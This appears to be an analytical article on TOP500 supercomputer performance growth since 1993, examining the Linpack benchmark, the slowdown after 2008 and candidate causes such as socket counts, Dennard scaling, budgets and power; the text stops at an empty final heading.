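# TOP500 performance development: three decades of exponential growth and its slowdown

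## The TOP500 list and its steady growth from 1993 to 2008

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers known to its editors. They have published it every June and November since 1993, always using the same test of speed, so the editions form one of the longest consistent records of computing power.

The TOP500 list grew out of yearly counts of the supercomputers each manufacturer had installed, which Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany published from 1986. The counts worked as long as "supercomputer" meant a vector computer, a machine that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, from Cray or one of a few rivals. By about 1990, companies were also selling small vector machines and massively parallel computers, which spread the work over hundreds or thousands of processors. A count gave the smallest of these machines the same weight as the largest. TOP500's *Introduction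 and Objectives* (1994) said that statistics based merely on the manufacturer's name had lost their use.

Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier spent two years trying other yardsticks, then gave up on a fixed definition. They decided to rank installed machines by speed and call the top 500 supercomputers. A fixed minimum speed would soon have let in ordinary computers, whereas the speed needed for 500th place rises with the technology. The number 500 came from market surveys. According to Strohmaier in *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*, more than 500 but fewer than 1,000 major vector systems existed at the time. He expected to compile the list only once, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Five months later, he and Meuer recalculated it to see how much had changed, and this time Strohmaier built a database that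 could track machines across editions.

### What the benchmark measures

The founders wanted measured speeds. Four of the list's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, recall in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015) "outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. The founders chose Linpack, a benchmark that began as an appendix to a 1979 software manual and that Jack Dongarra, now at the University of Tennessee, maintained. They chose it largely because results existed for most machines of interest. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks were closer to real scientific programs, but none of them had enough results to rank more than 40 percent of the systems.

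High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the parallel version of the benchmark, makes a computer solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. The system is dense, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables (LU factorization), swaps rows along the way to limit rounding errors (partial pivoting), and then works out the unknowns one after another. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fix the number of additions and multiplications at 2/3 *n*³ plus a smaller term of order *n*². Nobody counts these operations during the run. The testers time it and divide:

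speed = (2/3 *n*³ + smaller terms) / running time

With *n* = 100,000, the numerator is about 670 trillion operations, so a machine that finishes in 1,000 seconds runs at 670 billion floating-point operations per second (flop/s). Each site may choose *n* and tune the software. Large problems keep the processors busier, so the best result usually comes from a problem that nearly fills the memory. The list ranks machines by this best speed, called Rmax.

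For some early TOP500 entries, the editors had no result for the listed model. The rules allowed them to use the figure for the next smaller system instead, and in a few cases they interpolated between two measured sizes.

Rmax is best read as an upper bound on useful speed. HPL solves dense equations, which let a processor do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, so slow memory barely affects HPL results, though it does slow many scientific programs. Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's No. 1 machine with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high performance on a real scientific application. From 1993 to 2014, the winners reached on average 50 percent of the No. 1 machine's Rmax, or 45 percent without the obvious outliers. The winners' speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year and the No. 1 machines' by 1.89. This is decent evidence that Rmax tracks growth in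 useful speed, but weaker evidence of how fast everyday programs run, because they don't get the six to twelve months of preparation that a prize entry can take.

Rmax does not reflect improvements in algorithms. Strassen's method, for example, multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary method. A machine using it would finish sooner, but the formula would count operations the machine never did, so the rules forbid it. They also forbid solving the equations in low precision and refining the answer afterwards, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integers. The TOP500 therefore omits gains from better algorithms, even though a method that produces results ten times sooner helps a scientist as much as a machine that is ten times as fast.

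### Three series and how fast they grew

The first list, published in June 1993, was led by a CM-5 with 1,024 processors, built by Thinking Machines and installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It had an Rmax of 59.7 Gflop/s. The No. 500 system reached 422 Mflop/s, and all 500 systems together totaled 1.17 Tflop/s. Mega means a million (10⁶), giga 10⁹, tera 10¹², peta 10¹⁵ and exa 10¹⁸.

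These three numbers are the first points in the three series people usually plot: the performance of the No. 1 system, the entry level (the Rmax of No. 500, the minimum needed to make the list) and total performance (the sum over all 500 systems). The average is the total divided by 500, so it grows at the same rate.

If performance *P* grows by the same factor *g* every year, then after *t* years

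*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × *g*ᵗ, and so log *P*(*t*) = log *P*₀ + *t* × log *g*

The second equation describes a straight line with slope log *g*. On a chart whose vertical axis gives every factor of ten the same height, steady exponential growth is therefore straight, and slower growth is a shallower line. All three series look roughly straight on such a chart, as KTH's *top500 list a brief introduction* (2019), from the Swedish technical university, points out. Setting *g*ᵀ = 2 gives the doubling time:

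*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year up to 2008, which means it doubled about every 13 months (0.693 / 0.647 = 1.07 years). They compare this with Moore's law, originally an observation about how regularly the number of transistors on a chip doubles. The editors take it as a doubling of computing capability every 18 months, or a growth factor of 1.59 a year (0.693 / 0.464 = 1.49 years). Other authors use 24 months, or 1.41 a year. The choice affects how far supercomputers can be said to "beat Moore's law", because over fifteen years 1.91 compounds to a factor of about 16,000, 1.59 to about 1,000, and 1.41 to about 180. The list grew faster than both versions, which the editors attribute to machines with more and more processors.

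The endpoints are easy to check against the June 2008 figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2008):

| Series | June 1993 | June 2008 | Multiple | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 59.7 Gflop/s | 1.026 Pflop/s | 17,000 | 1.92 | 12.8 months |
| No. 500 | 422 Mflop/s | 9.0 Tflop/s | 21,000 | 1.94 | 12.5 months |
| Total | 1.17 Tflop/s | 11.7 Pflop/s | 10,000 | 1.85 | 13.5 months |

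Fits over shorter periods gave slightly different growth rates. In *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* (2001), Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues found that performance at the entry level doubled every year, while other ranks grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Feitelson, an outside analyst, used the lists from 1997 to 2003 in *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data* and found that performance doubled every 13.5 months at rank 500 but every 16.6 months at rank 16. He considered the data for the very highest ranks too noisy for a reliable fit.

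### Jumps at the top, a smooth climb at the bottom

The speed of the No. 1 machine rose unevenly. The CM-5 led only one list before Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, built by Fujitsu, replaced it in November 1993 with twice the speed. The first system above 1 Tflop/s was ASCI Red, which Intel built for a US Department of Energy program in defense computing. It entered the list at 1.068 Tflop/s in June 1997 and, with upgrades, kept first place through June 2000, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*.

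The biggest leap of the period came in June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine for climate and earth science with 5,120 processors, reached 35.86 Tflop/s, almost five times the speed of the previous leader. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls this leap unparalleled in the list's history. The No. 1 system's performance then stayed the same for two years.

IBM's BlueGene/L ended the pause in November 2004 with 70.72 Tflop/s. It went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and grew there in stages to 136.8, 280.6 and finally 478.2 Tflop/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. The record stayed at 280.6 Tflop/s for two years, including the three lists before the final upgrade. Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos that paired ordinary processors with an advanced version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation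 3, then more than doubled the record. *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* reports that it passed 1 Pflop/s at 3:30 a.m. on May 26, 2008.

The entry level grew more steadily than the top system. It rose by 23 percent in the half-year to June 2001, 46 percent in the half-year to November 2002, 41 percent in the half-year to November 2005 and 53 percent in the half-year to June 2008. Perfectly steady growth by a factor of 1.91 a year would give 38 percent each half-year. The entry level rose from 134 to 850 Gflop/s between June 2002 and November 2004, while the Earth Simulator stayed at the top with unchanged performance until BlueGene/L replaced it.

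A single new machine can raise the No. 1 speed, whereas the entry level depends on hundreds of separate purchases. Without the Earth Simulator, the top speed in June 2002 would have been about a fifth as high. The speed at 500th place would have barely changed, because the next machine down would have moved up, and machines at that end of the list are nearly identical in speed. Feitelson found that speed falls roughly as rank to the power −0.7, which makes the typical gap between ranks 500 and 501 about 0.14 percent. One machine affects the list's total performance less than the top speed but more than the entry level; the Earth Simulator supplied 16 percent of the total in June 2002.

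This matters for anyone looking for a change of trend. Ending the table above one list earlier, in November 2007, lowers the growth factor for No. 1 from 1.92 to 1.86, but the factor for No. 500 only from 1.94 to 1.93. Two flat years were normal for No. 1, so a real slowdown there could go unnoticed for a long time, while at No. 500 it would have been unmistakable within two years.

### The forecasts of the early 2000s

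Performance grew steadily enough that the list's editors extrapolated it. In 2001, Dongarra and colleagues fitted exponential growth to six years of lists and predicted that by 2005 the first 100 Tflop/s system would appear and the entry level would reach 1 Tflop/s. They expected the first 1 Pflop/s system in about 2010. In 2003, Strohmaier repeated the predictions for 2005 and put the first petaflop system "towards the end of the decade".

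All three predictions came true on time or early. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) for that June list BlueGene/L at 136.8 Tflop/s and the entry level at 1.166 Tflop/s, up from 850 Gflop/s six months before. The slowest machine on the list had about the power of the entire first list. Roadrunner arrived in 2008, two years ahead of the predicted date of 2010. Feitelson had predicted 2008 or 2009 from the same kind of regularity.

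The correct forecasts do not all deserve the same credit. The 100 Tflop/s forecast came true only because of BlueGene/L, which was still the only system above that mark in November 2005. If it had been delayed by a year, the forecast would have failed even though the trend was sound. The petaflop forecast depended less on a single machine, since by November 2008 Jaguar at Oak Ridge National Laboratory was only narrowly behind an upgraded Roadrunner. The entry-level forecast was the best test of the trend because it required 500 machines to pass 1 Tflop/s, which they did in the year the editors had predicted.

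### Turnover

Because the entry level rose this fast, machines dropped off the list quickly. Strohmaier reported in 2003 that turnover, the number of systems on a list that were not on the previous one, averaged about 160 per half-year. At that pace, a machine at rank 100 fell off the list within two to three years. Strohmaier and colleagues later reported an average turnover of about 190 for the period up to 2012, with a mean system age of 1.26 years.

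Turnover on the list is closely tied to growth in performance. At a growth rate of 1.91 times a year, the entry level rises by a factor of 1.38 in six months. By Feitelson's rule relating speed to rank, a machine 1.38 times as fast as No. 500 stands near rank 315, so roughly 185 machines below it must drop out by the next edition, which is close to the number the editors counted.

Turnover on individual lists varied from the average, mostly upward in the later years. The last system on the November 2005 list would have ranked 279th six months earlier, which means about 220 systems had been replaced. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) for that month describe this turnover as larger than usual. The last system on the June 2008 list would have ranked 200th on the previous one, so about 300 systems had dropped off in six months, the most in the project's history. The main reason was the spread of quad-core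 processors, which 283 of the 500 systems already had and which HPL uses very efficiently.

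## The slowdown found between 2008 and 2013

Turnover fell to its lowest level in two decades in June 2014, six years after its record high. The last system on the June 2014 list would have ranked 384th on the previous one, so only about 116 machines had dropped off in six months, compared with an average of about 190 up to 2012. The top ten had one newcomer, at No. 10. TOP500's highlights for that list described growth as historically low for the second time in a row.

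Total performance had reached 274 Pflop/s, up 23 percent from 223 Pflop/s in June 2013. It had grown by 81 percent in the year before that, from 123 Pflop/s. The Register's *Top500* (2013) projected that at that pace the 500 systems would total 1 Eflop/s in about two years, but two years later their total was 363 Pflop/s.

In June 2014, the editors calculated that the performance of the No. 500 system, the last on the list, had grown by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 but by only 55 percent a year since. They wrote then that No. 500 "appears to be" on a different growth path. By November 2014, when only about 78 systems dropped off the list, they had changed this wording in TOP500's highlights to "clearly is".

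The change was not visible at first in the list's total performance, which grew by a factor of 1.80 a year from June 2008 to June 2013, close to the 1.85 of the first fifteen years. According to the editors, a few very large new systems had made up for weaker growth lower down the list. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2013 with 33.86 Pflop/s, which equals more than half of the 61 Pflop/s rise in the total over that half-year. After that, very large systems stopped being added, and by November 2014 eight of the top ten dated from 2011 or 2012.

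Press reports sometimes merged the two slowdowns. The Register's *Supercomputing speed growth hits 'historical low' in new TOP500 list* (2014) gave 55 percent as the recent growth of supercomputing speeds overall, but that figure belongs to No. 500 alone. The following figures come from the highlights of the four lists up to TOP500's edition of November 2015:

| List | Entry level | Growth in a year | Total | Growth in a year | Systems that dropped off |
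|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 133.7 Tflop/s | 38% | 274 Pflop/s | 23% | about 116 |
| November 2014 | 153.4 Tflop/s | 30% | 309 Pflop/s | 24% | about 78 |
| June 2015 | 165.1 Tflop/s | 23% | 363 Pflop/s | 32% | about 81 |
| November 2015 | 206.3 Tflop/s | 34% | 420 Pflop/s | 36% | about 132 |

### More sockets or better ones

In November 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues published an analysis of the slowdown. For No. 500, they fitted one exponential curve up to 2008 and another from 2008 on. The growth factor fell from 1.91 a year to 1.55, so the doubling time lengthened from 13 months to 19. For the average of all 500 systems, they put the break in 2013 and reported a "similar slowdown" without giving a rate. They had only two years of data after that break.

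An annual growth factor of 1.55 is slightly below the editors' Moore's law rate of 1.59. Before 2008, performance on the list had grown faster than Moore's law by a factor of 1.20 a year (1.91 / 1.59). To check whether additional processors explained the extra growth, the editors counted processor sockets. A socket holds one processor package, which may contain many cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions. Counting sockets therefore helps distinguish performance gained by adding processors from performance gained by using better ones.

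To measure the two separately, they took only the new systems from each list, since the rest reflect the technology of earlier years. They then removed every machine with vector processors, SIMD processors (in which many simple units carry out the same instruction at once) or accelerators such as GPUs. One of these chips can do far more or far less arithmetic than an ordinary processor, so a change in the share of machines using them could be mistaken for a trend in the number of sockets.

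For any one machine, the decomposition is exact:

Rmax = number of sockets × Rmax per socket

If both terms on the right grow exponentially, their annual growth factors multiply:

| Period | Growth per socket | Growth in number of sockets | Product | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2008 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| After 2008 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.55 | 1.55 (No. 500) |

Speed per socket grew at the same rate throughout. The number of sockets in a typical new system had been doubling every 2.7 years, but after 2008 it grew by only 7 percent a year, a rate that would double it in about ten years. On a logarithmic scale, this change accounts for roughly 90 percent of the drop in the annual growth factor for performance from 1.91 to 1.55. Because the number of sockets was still rising, The Next Platform overstated the slowdown when it reported from a conference that month that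 there had been fewer sockets since about 2008.

Performance per socket kept growing steadily even though individual cores had almost stopped getting faster in the second half of the 2000s, because chipmakers put more cores into each package. In June 2008, nearly all systems on the list used processors with two or four cores. By June 2015, according to TOP500, 88 percent used processors with at least eight cores, and 47 percent used processors with at least ten. HPL divides well among cores, so adding cores could raise Rmax as well as making each core faster had done before.

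Supercomputer performance grew more slowly because buyers nearly stopped increasing the number of sockets, not because processors improved more slowly. Up to 2014, a buyer who replaced an old machine still got 45 percent more speed per socket for every year of waiting, but the 29 percent increase in sockets that used to come with it had almost disappeared. The reasons involve power, budgets and prices, and can't be determined from socket counts alone.

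### From 1,000-fold to 100-fold

Strohmaier and colleagues compare the two periods over 11 years:

1.91¹¹ ≈ 1,230

1.55¹¹ ≈ 124

They round these to 1,000 and 100. The roughly tenfold difference comes from slower growth in the number of sockets. Better sockets give a factor of 1.45¹¹, or about 60, in both cases. More sockets give 1.29¹¹, or about 16, at the old rate and 1.07¹¹, or about 2, at the new one. The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation, since only seven of the 11 years had passed when they made it.

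From this they predicted that performance over the next decade would fall short of the historical trend by almost a factor of ten. They also warned of an "even more substantial slowdown" once a weakening of Moore's law affected the sockets themselves. The list had become more exposed to such a weakening because, by their decomposition, better sockets supplied about 85 percent of growth after 2008, measured on a logarithmic scale, up from about 60 percent before. If annual performance growth per socket fell from a factor of 1.45 to 1.25 while the number of sockets kept rising by 7 percent a year, system performance would grow by a factor of 1.34 a year, or about 25-fold in 11 years.

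### How firm the break is

The paper gives no uncertainty ranges for its rates, and it chooses 2008 and 2013 as break points without statistically testing other dates. The choice of 2008 is worth checking because a trend that starts from a high point will look slow, and the spread of quad-core processors had made the June 2008 list unusually strong. The performance needed to enter the list had more than doubled in a year, from the 4.005 Tflop/s reported in TOP500's highlights of June 2007.

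The choice of starting year affects the measured growth rate, but not enough to explain the slowdown. The entry level grew by a factor of 1.52 a year from June 2008 to June 2015, or 1.59 a year if measured from June 2007. At the old rate of 1.91, it would have reached about 830 Tflop/s in June 2015 counting from 2008, or 710 Tflop/s counting from 2007. The actual level was 165 Tflop/s, less than a quarter of either figure.

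The slowdown is more certain than its exact date. In the half-year to June 2008, the entry level rose faster than the old trend, so the June 2008 list looks more like the last strong one before the slowdown than the turning point. The Next Platform (2019) instead places the turn on that list, where it claims No. 500 fell just short of its expected performance.

It is also unclear how sharp the turn was. In 2019, Strohmaier called the change "a real clean break" with very stable exponential rates on both sides. The entry level up to 2015 looks less tidy. It grew by a factor of 1.61 a year from June 2008 to June 2013, then by 1.31 a year to June 2015 (or 1.35 to November 2015). A single rate of 1.55 averages over this difference. Two or three years are too few to tell a second break from a run of weak lists, but the distinction matters for the forecast, because growth would fall short of 100-fold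 if it kept slowing.

Tianhe-2 arrived exactly at the supposed break and made the slowdown in total performance look sharper, but growth would have halved even without it. Excluding the machine, the total would have grown by about 54 percent in the year to June 2013 and by 27 percent in the year after.

Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues also found a clear break in the second half of 2013 in *Green HPC* (2024). They repeated the finding in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), where growth remains exponential after the break. They used the same lists and read the break off a chart, so their work confirms that outsiders see the same break but adds no new evidence about its cause. Feldman, in *TOP500 Meanderings* (2017), likewise found that total growth fell below the Moore's law rate in about 2013.

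#### Accelerators

Benhari and colleagues object that the 2015 study predates the era of GPUs and covers only homogeneous systems, those without accelerators. The socket analysis did exclude systems with accelerators, but the fits for No. 500 and for the average used every system on the list, so the finding of a slowdown doesn't depend on that exclusion.

The explanation does depend on whether accelerators are counted, at least for the top of the list. In June 2015, 90 of the 500 systems used accelerators, up from 53 two years earlier. They included Nos. 1, 2, 6 and 8, which together supplied 17 percent of the list's total performance. For these machines, the number of ordinary sockets is a poor measure of how much hardware a laboratory bought.

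The matching figures in the table also measure different things. The product of 1.45 and 1.07 describes the average new system without accelerators, whereas the observed 1.55 is the growth of one position on the list. Growth factors of averages don't have to multiply exactly, even though the decomposition is exact for each machine. The agreement makes sense if ordinary clusters determined growth near the bottom of the list. The two factors can't explain the list's total performance, which kept growing by 80 percent a year until 2013 while the number of sockets in the sample barely rose.

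#### The No. 1 system

Growth in the speed of the fastest machines showed no clear break by 2014. The editors' growth factor of 1.89 a year for No. 1 comes from a single fit to the whole period, so it doesn't show whether growth changed along the way. Growth rates calculated from the November lists in their paper rise from a factor of 1.83 a year between 1993 and 2008 to 1.98 between 2008 and 2013. Including 2014, when Tianhe-2 stayed in first place without an upgrade, lowers the second figure to 1.77. The No. 1 speed rises too unevenly for six years of data to show whether its growth slowed.

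The paper nevertheless states near its end that growth in the performance of the largest systems "has clearly slowed". Its data support this for No. 500 and, more tentatively, for the average. For No. 1, they show that the same system had led the list for two years, as the Earth Simulator had before it.

Experts disagreed about the same list, probably because they were looking at different parts of it. In May 2014, a month before the editors reported the new growth path at No. 500, Kogge's conference keynote *Reading the Tea-Leaves* (2014) presented "unbroken growth" in Rmax by a factor of 1.88 a year. The slides don't identify the systems in the chart, but the rate is almost the same as the 1.89 for No. 1. If Kogge plotted machines near the top, each reading was right for its part of the list.

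### Whether Linpack distorts the trend

A more basic objection is that all these rates come from HPL, which few scientific programs resemble. Even if HPL overstates useful speed, it distorts the growth rate only if the ratio of useful speed to Rmax changes over time. If useful speed is always half of Rmax, for example, both grow by the same factor.

The editors used a comparison with Gordon Bell Prize winners to address the possibility that Linpack had created the apparent slowdown. The winners' performance grew slightly more slowly (by a factor of 1.85 a year against 1.89), so the gap between application speed and Rmax widened by about 2 percent a year. The average ratio of application speed to Rmax was only 10 to 20 percent higher in the first ten years than in the last ten. To produce the break at No. 500 artificially, the gap would have had to start changing by about 23 percent a year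 in 2008 (1.91 / 1.55). Linpack would also have had to understate progress more each year, whereas the usual complaint is that it overstates machines' performance.

Strohmaier and colleagues add that the two series have a correlation of 0.99, calculated from the logarithms of the speeds. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the No. 1 speed grew about 270,000-fold over the period, and any two series that grow that much together will correlate almost perfectly. The ratio between the two speeds still ranged from 14 percent in 2003 to 160 percent in 2001, when the prize went to a special-purpose machine that was not on the list.

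The prize winners also ran on machines at or near the top of the list, so their speeds can't confirm a slowdown at the bottom. Those speeds rose from 409 Tflop/s in 2008 to 11 Pflop/s in 2013, a factor of 1.93 a year. This increase supports the long-run growth rate of the largest systems and, like the No. 1 series, shows no slowdown among them by 2013.

The editors believed that the details of a benchmark should have very little influence on the major trends, provided it ran on as wide a variety of machines as Linpack. The 2024 paper by Benhari and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. It compares HPL with a test from Graph500, a separate ranking, that searches a large network of linked points and depends heavily on moving data. From November 2014 to November 2018, performance among the top 15 grew 4.5-fold on HPL but only 1.6-fold on the search test. Some of the difference may come from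 which sites chose to take part, since each ranking has its own top 15 and Graph500 had fewer than 200 entries in July 2015.

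## Why growth slowed: chips, power, budgets and costs

The first explanation for the slowdown was the recession that began in 2007. The Next Platform (2019) reports that people at the time were discussing cuts in government and corporate spending. This explanation fits the socket counts, since buyers with less money get fewer processors even as each processor keeps improving.

A temporary cut in spending, though, should make the line on the chart dip and then climb at its old slope, or more steeply while buyers catch up. At No. 500 the slope fell and stayed low long after the downturn ended. The entry level grew even more slowly after 2013 than before, whereas a recovery should have raised its growth rate. Total performance, meanwhile, kept growing at almost its old rate through the recession. Tight budgets may have slowed growth on the first few lists after 2008, but they are a poor explanation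 for the slow growth in 2014.

### Dennard scaling

A longer-lasting cause lies in the physics of chips. Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per unit of chip area, a rule known as Dennard scaling. It follows from the formula for a chip's power, which Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, a set of projections for Sandia National Laboratories, give as

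*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

*C* is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, *V* the voltage, *f* the clock frequency and *α* the average share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle.

Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k*. Capacitance depends on the area of the transistor's gate, which falls by *k*², divided by the thickness of the insulating layer under it, which falls by *k*. Capacitance therefore falls by *k*. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the frequency can rise by *k*. If the voltage falls by *k* as well, the power of each transistor changes by

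(1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*²

The same area now holds *k*² times as many transistors, so power per area stays constant. If the voltage stops falling, the middle term becomes 1, each transistor uses as much power as before, and power per area rises by a factor of *k*².

With *k* = 1.4, one generation changes the quantities by these factors:

| | Voltage falls by *k* | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
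|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per area | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

If voltage stays fixed, a chip that uses 100 watts is followed by one of the same size that uses 196 watts after one generation and 384 watts after two. Kogge and Resnick put the limit of inexpensive air cooling at not much more than 100 watts. Voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when off, and the leakage also heats the chip.

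Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds, which levelled off at about 3 GHz from 2004. A 2006 industry roadmap still projected 20 GHz by 2012. As the last column shows, a fixed frequency isn't enough to keep power density constant. Voltage must also fall by about 15 percent per generation, roughly half the cut that Dennard scaling required. Chipmakers used the additional transistors for more cores. Kogge and Resnick found that the ten fastest systems had one core per socket before 2004, and that the number grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year afterwards.

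Kogge and Resnick place the change in about 2004 and The Next Platform places it between 2005 and 2007, but the list's entry level still grew by a factor of 1.98 a year between June 2005 and June 2008, slightly above the old trend. The move to two and then four cores per processor may have hidden the loss for a while.

### Two groups of buyers

Strohmaier linked the end of Dennard scaling to the TOP500's slowdown in a June 2019 talk reported by The Next Platform. Companies own most of the systems near the bottom of the list, and he argued that they are the most sensitive to value for money. Dennard scaling had accustomed them to large gains from each new machine. When the gains shrank, some delayed purchases and others bought less performance than they otherwise would have, which affected the list's entry level almost immediately.

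National laboratories and other large public centers have fairly stable yearly budgets. According to Strohmaier, they responded by saving for another year or two until they could afford the improvement they were used to. Their machines became larger relative to the rest of the list, and since these machines dominate the list's total performance, growth in the total did not slow until 2013.

Saving longer for each machine can only postpone a slowdown. A laboratory that stretches its buying cycle from four years to six has 50 percent more to spend on each machine, but to gain another 50 percent it would have to stretch the cycle to nine. Saving also seems too small to explain the whole delay, because the total outgrew the editors' trend for No. 500 by a factor of 2.1 over the five years to 2013. The Next Platform suggests that GPUs and Intel's many-core Xeon Phi chips filled some of the gap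 at the top. Switching to accelerators also gives only a one-time boost, because their clock speeds aren't rising either.

The list became more top-heavy between June 2008 and June 2013, as the average system went from 2.6 to 4.6 times as fast as No. 500. The ratio had been 5.5 in 1993, and it fell back to 3.4 by June 2018. These ratios are calculated from the totals in Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018). *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021) also finds the widest gap between No. 1 and the median system in June 2013. Its figure of almost 400 to 1 must be too high, since Tianhe-2, then No. 1, was only about 350 times as fast as No. 500.

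These ratios are consistent with Strohmaier's account, but they do not show that laboratories saved for longer, which he offered as speculation. A better test would be to fit separate growth curves for companies and public centers and compare how often each group bought systems.

### Sockets that kept improving

The account is also hard to reconcile with the editors' own 2015 analysis, in which Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of a socket grew as fast after 2008 as before. If the end of Dennard scaling had made new machines poorer value, that growth should have slowed.

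One possible explanation is that Rmax per socket overstates what companies gained. Doubling the clock speed doubles the speed of almost any program, whereas doubling the number of cores helps HPL more than most other software. A company could therefore be disappointed with a processor that scored very well on HPL. Testing this explanation would require data on how fast commercial programs ran on successive generations of processors.

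The other way out is cost. The number of sockets a buyer can afford is

number of sockets = budget / cost per socket

where the cost includes the socket's share of memory, network, electricity and cooling. If budgets kept growing as before, the slower growth in sockets means that the cost per socket rose 21 percent a year faster than its earlier trend (1.29 / 1.07), which adds up to a factor of three over the six years to 2014. An increase that large should be easy to find in purchase records.

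The available power data suggest the opposite. Kogge and Resnick divided the total power of each top-ten system, including memory and network, by its number of sockets. For conventional systems, the result grew by a factor of 1.32 a year before 2004, reached nearly 700 watts and then dropped sharply. Power per socket therefore rose while the list was growing fast and fell before the slowdown. Systems with accelerators used considerably more power per socket, but the editors had excluded those from their count. The company clusters at the bottom of the list may also differ from the top ten, so their power per socket could still have been higher.

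Price is harder to check because the TOP500 doesn't record it. Users often ask for costs, and Strohmaier and colleagues replied that such data would need a consistent, precise definition, which is hard to formulate. Settling the question would require contract prices for new systems without accelerators, mainly from the lower half of the list and from about 2004 to 2014, with the price of processors separated from that of memory, networks, storage and maintenance. The same buyers' budgets would be just as important, because flat budgets and rising prices have the same effect on the number of sockets.

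Market forecasts hint that budgets matter more. Feldman reports that in 2012 one analyst firm expected sales of high-performance servers to grow by 7.3 percent a year, and that in 2010 another had forecast 7.0 percent. If spending grows by 7 percent a year and the cost of a socket stays the same, the number of sockets also grows by 7 percent, which is the rate the editors measured after 2008. These forecasts covered a whole market, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the period before 2008 was the unusual one, when the number of sockets grew faster than most budgets can grow for long.

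### Power

Feldman found "no definitive cause" for the slowdown in 2017 but named power as a major limit on adding servers. A site with a fixed power supply can increase performance only as fast as its machines become more efficient:

Rmax = power × Rmax per watt

Kogge and Resnick found that the energy per operation of the best top-ten systems fell to about 0.6 of its previous value each year. At constant power, this allows performance to grow by a factor of 1.67 a year. Top-ten performance grew by a factor of 1.88 a year, so power had to increase as well. The largest draws were 1 to 3 megawatts (MW) until 2008, then climbed rapidly to between 10 and 20 MW. The midpoint of the range rose about sevenfold, and another increase of that size would have required more than 100 MW per machine.

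This may explain the delay until 2013 better than saving does. The largest centers could keep up the old growth rate for a few years by using far more electricity, until they reached the limits of their buildings. Benhari and colleagues found that the average power consumption of the top 25 systems was almost constant from 2014 to 2018, just after growth in total performance had slowed. Consumption then rose until 2023, but the old growth rate didn't return. Total performance grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year between June 2018 and June 2026, from 1.21 to 18.74 Eflop/s, so power can't have been the only constraint.

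Feldman's article gives the highest power draw on the list as 2.0 kilowatts in 2007, for ASC Purple, and 17.8 kilowatts in 2017, for Tianhe-2, but both figures should be in megawatts. The table combines his figure for Tianhe-2 with later ones from Strohmaier's 2018 slides, the 2024 paper by Benhari and colleagues, TOP500 (2026) for El Capitan, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). All six machines in the table have held first place.

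| System | Rmax | Power | Gflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 33.9 Pflop/s | 17.8 MW | 1.9 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 Pflop/s | 15.4 MW | 6.0 |
| Summit (June 2018) | 122.3 Pflop/s | 8.8 MW | 13.9 |
| Frontier | 1.194 Eflop/s | 22.7 MW | 52.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 Eflop/s | 29.7 MW | 60.9 |
| LineShine | 2.198 Eflop/s | 42.2 MW | 52.1 |

LineShine is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2 because it is 27 times as efficient and draws 2.4 times as much power. It has no accelerators and is less efficient than El Capitan, which it passed partly by drawing 42 percent more power.

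Efficiency improved more than some experts had feared. *Using the TOP500 to Trace and Project Technology and Architecture Trends* (Kogge and Dysart, 2011) projected the power of future systems for three types of design: conventional processors, many slow low-power processors, and processors combined with GPU-like chips. According to Benhari and colleagues, the paper concluded that only the combined type would reach 1 Eflop/s, at up to 100 MW. Frontier, which is of that type, passed 1 Eflop/s with 22.7 MW, or 19 picojoules per operation. This is just under the 20-picojoule goal of a US defense research program, although that goal was based on theoretical peak speed and Frontier's figure uses Rmax, a stricter measure.

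### What the largest machines cost

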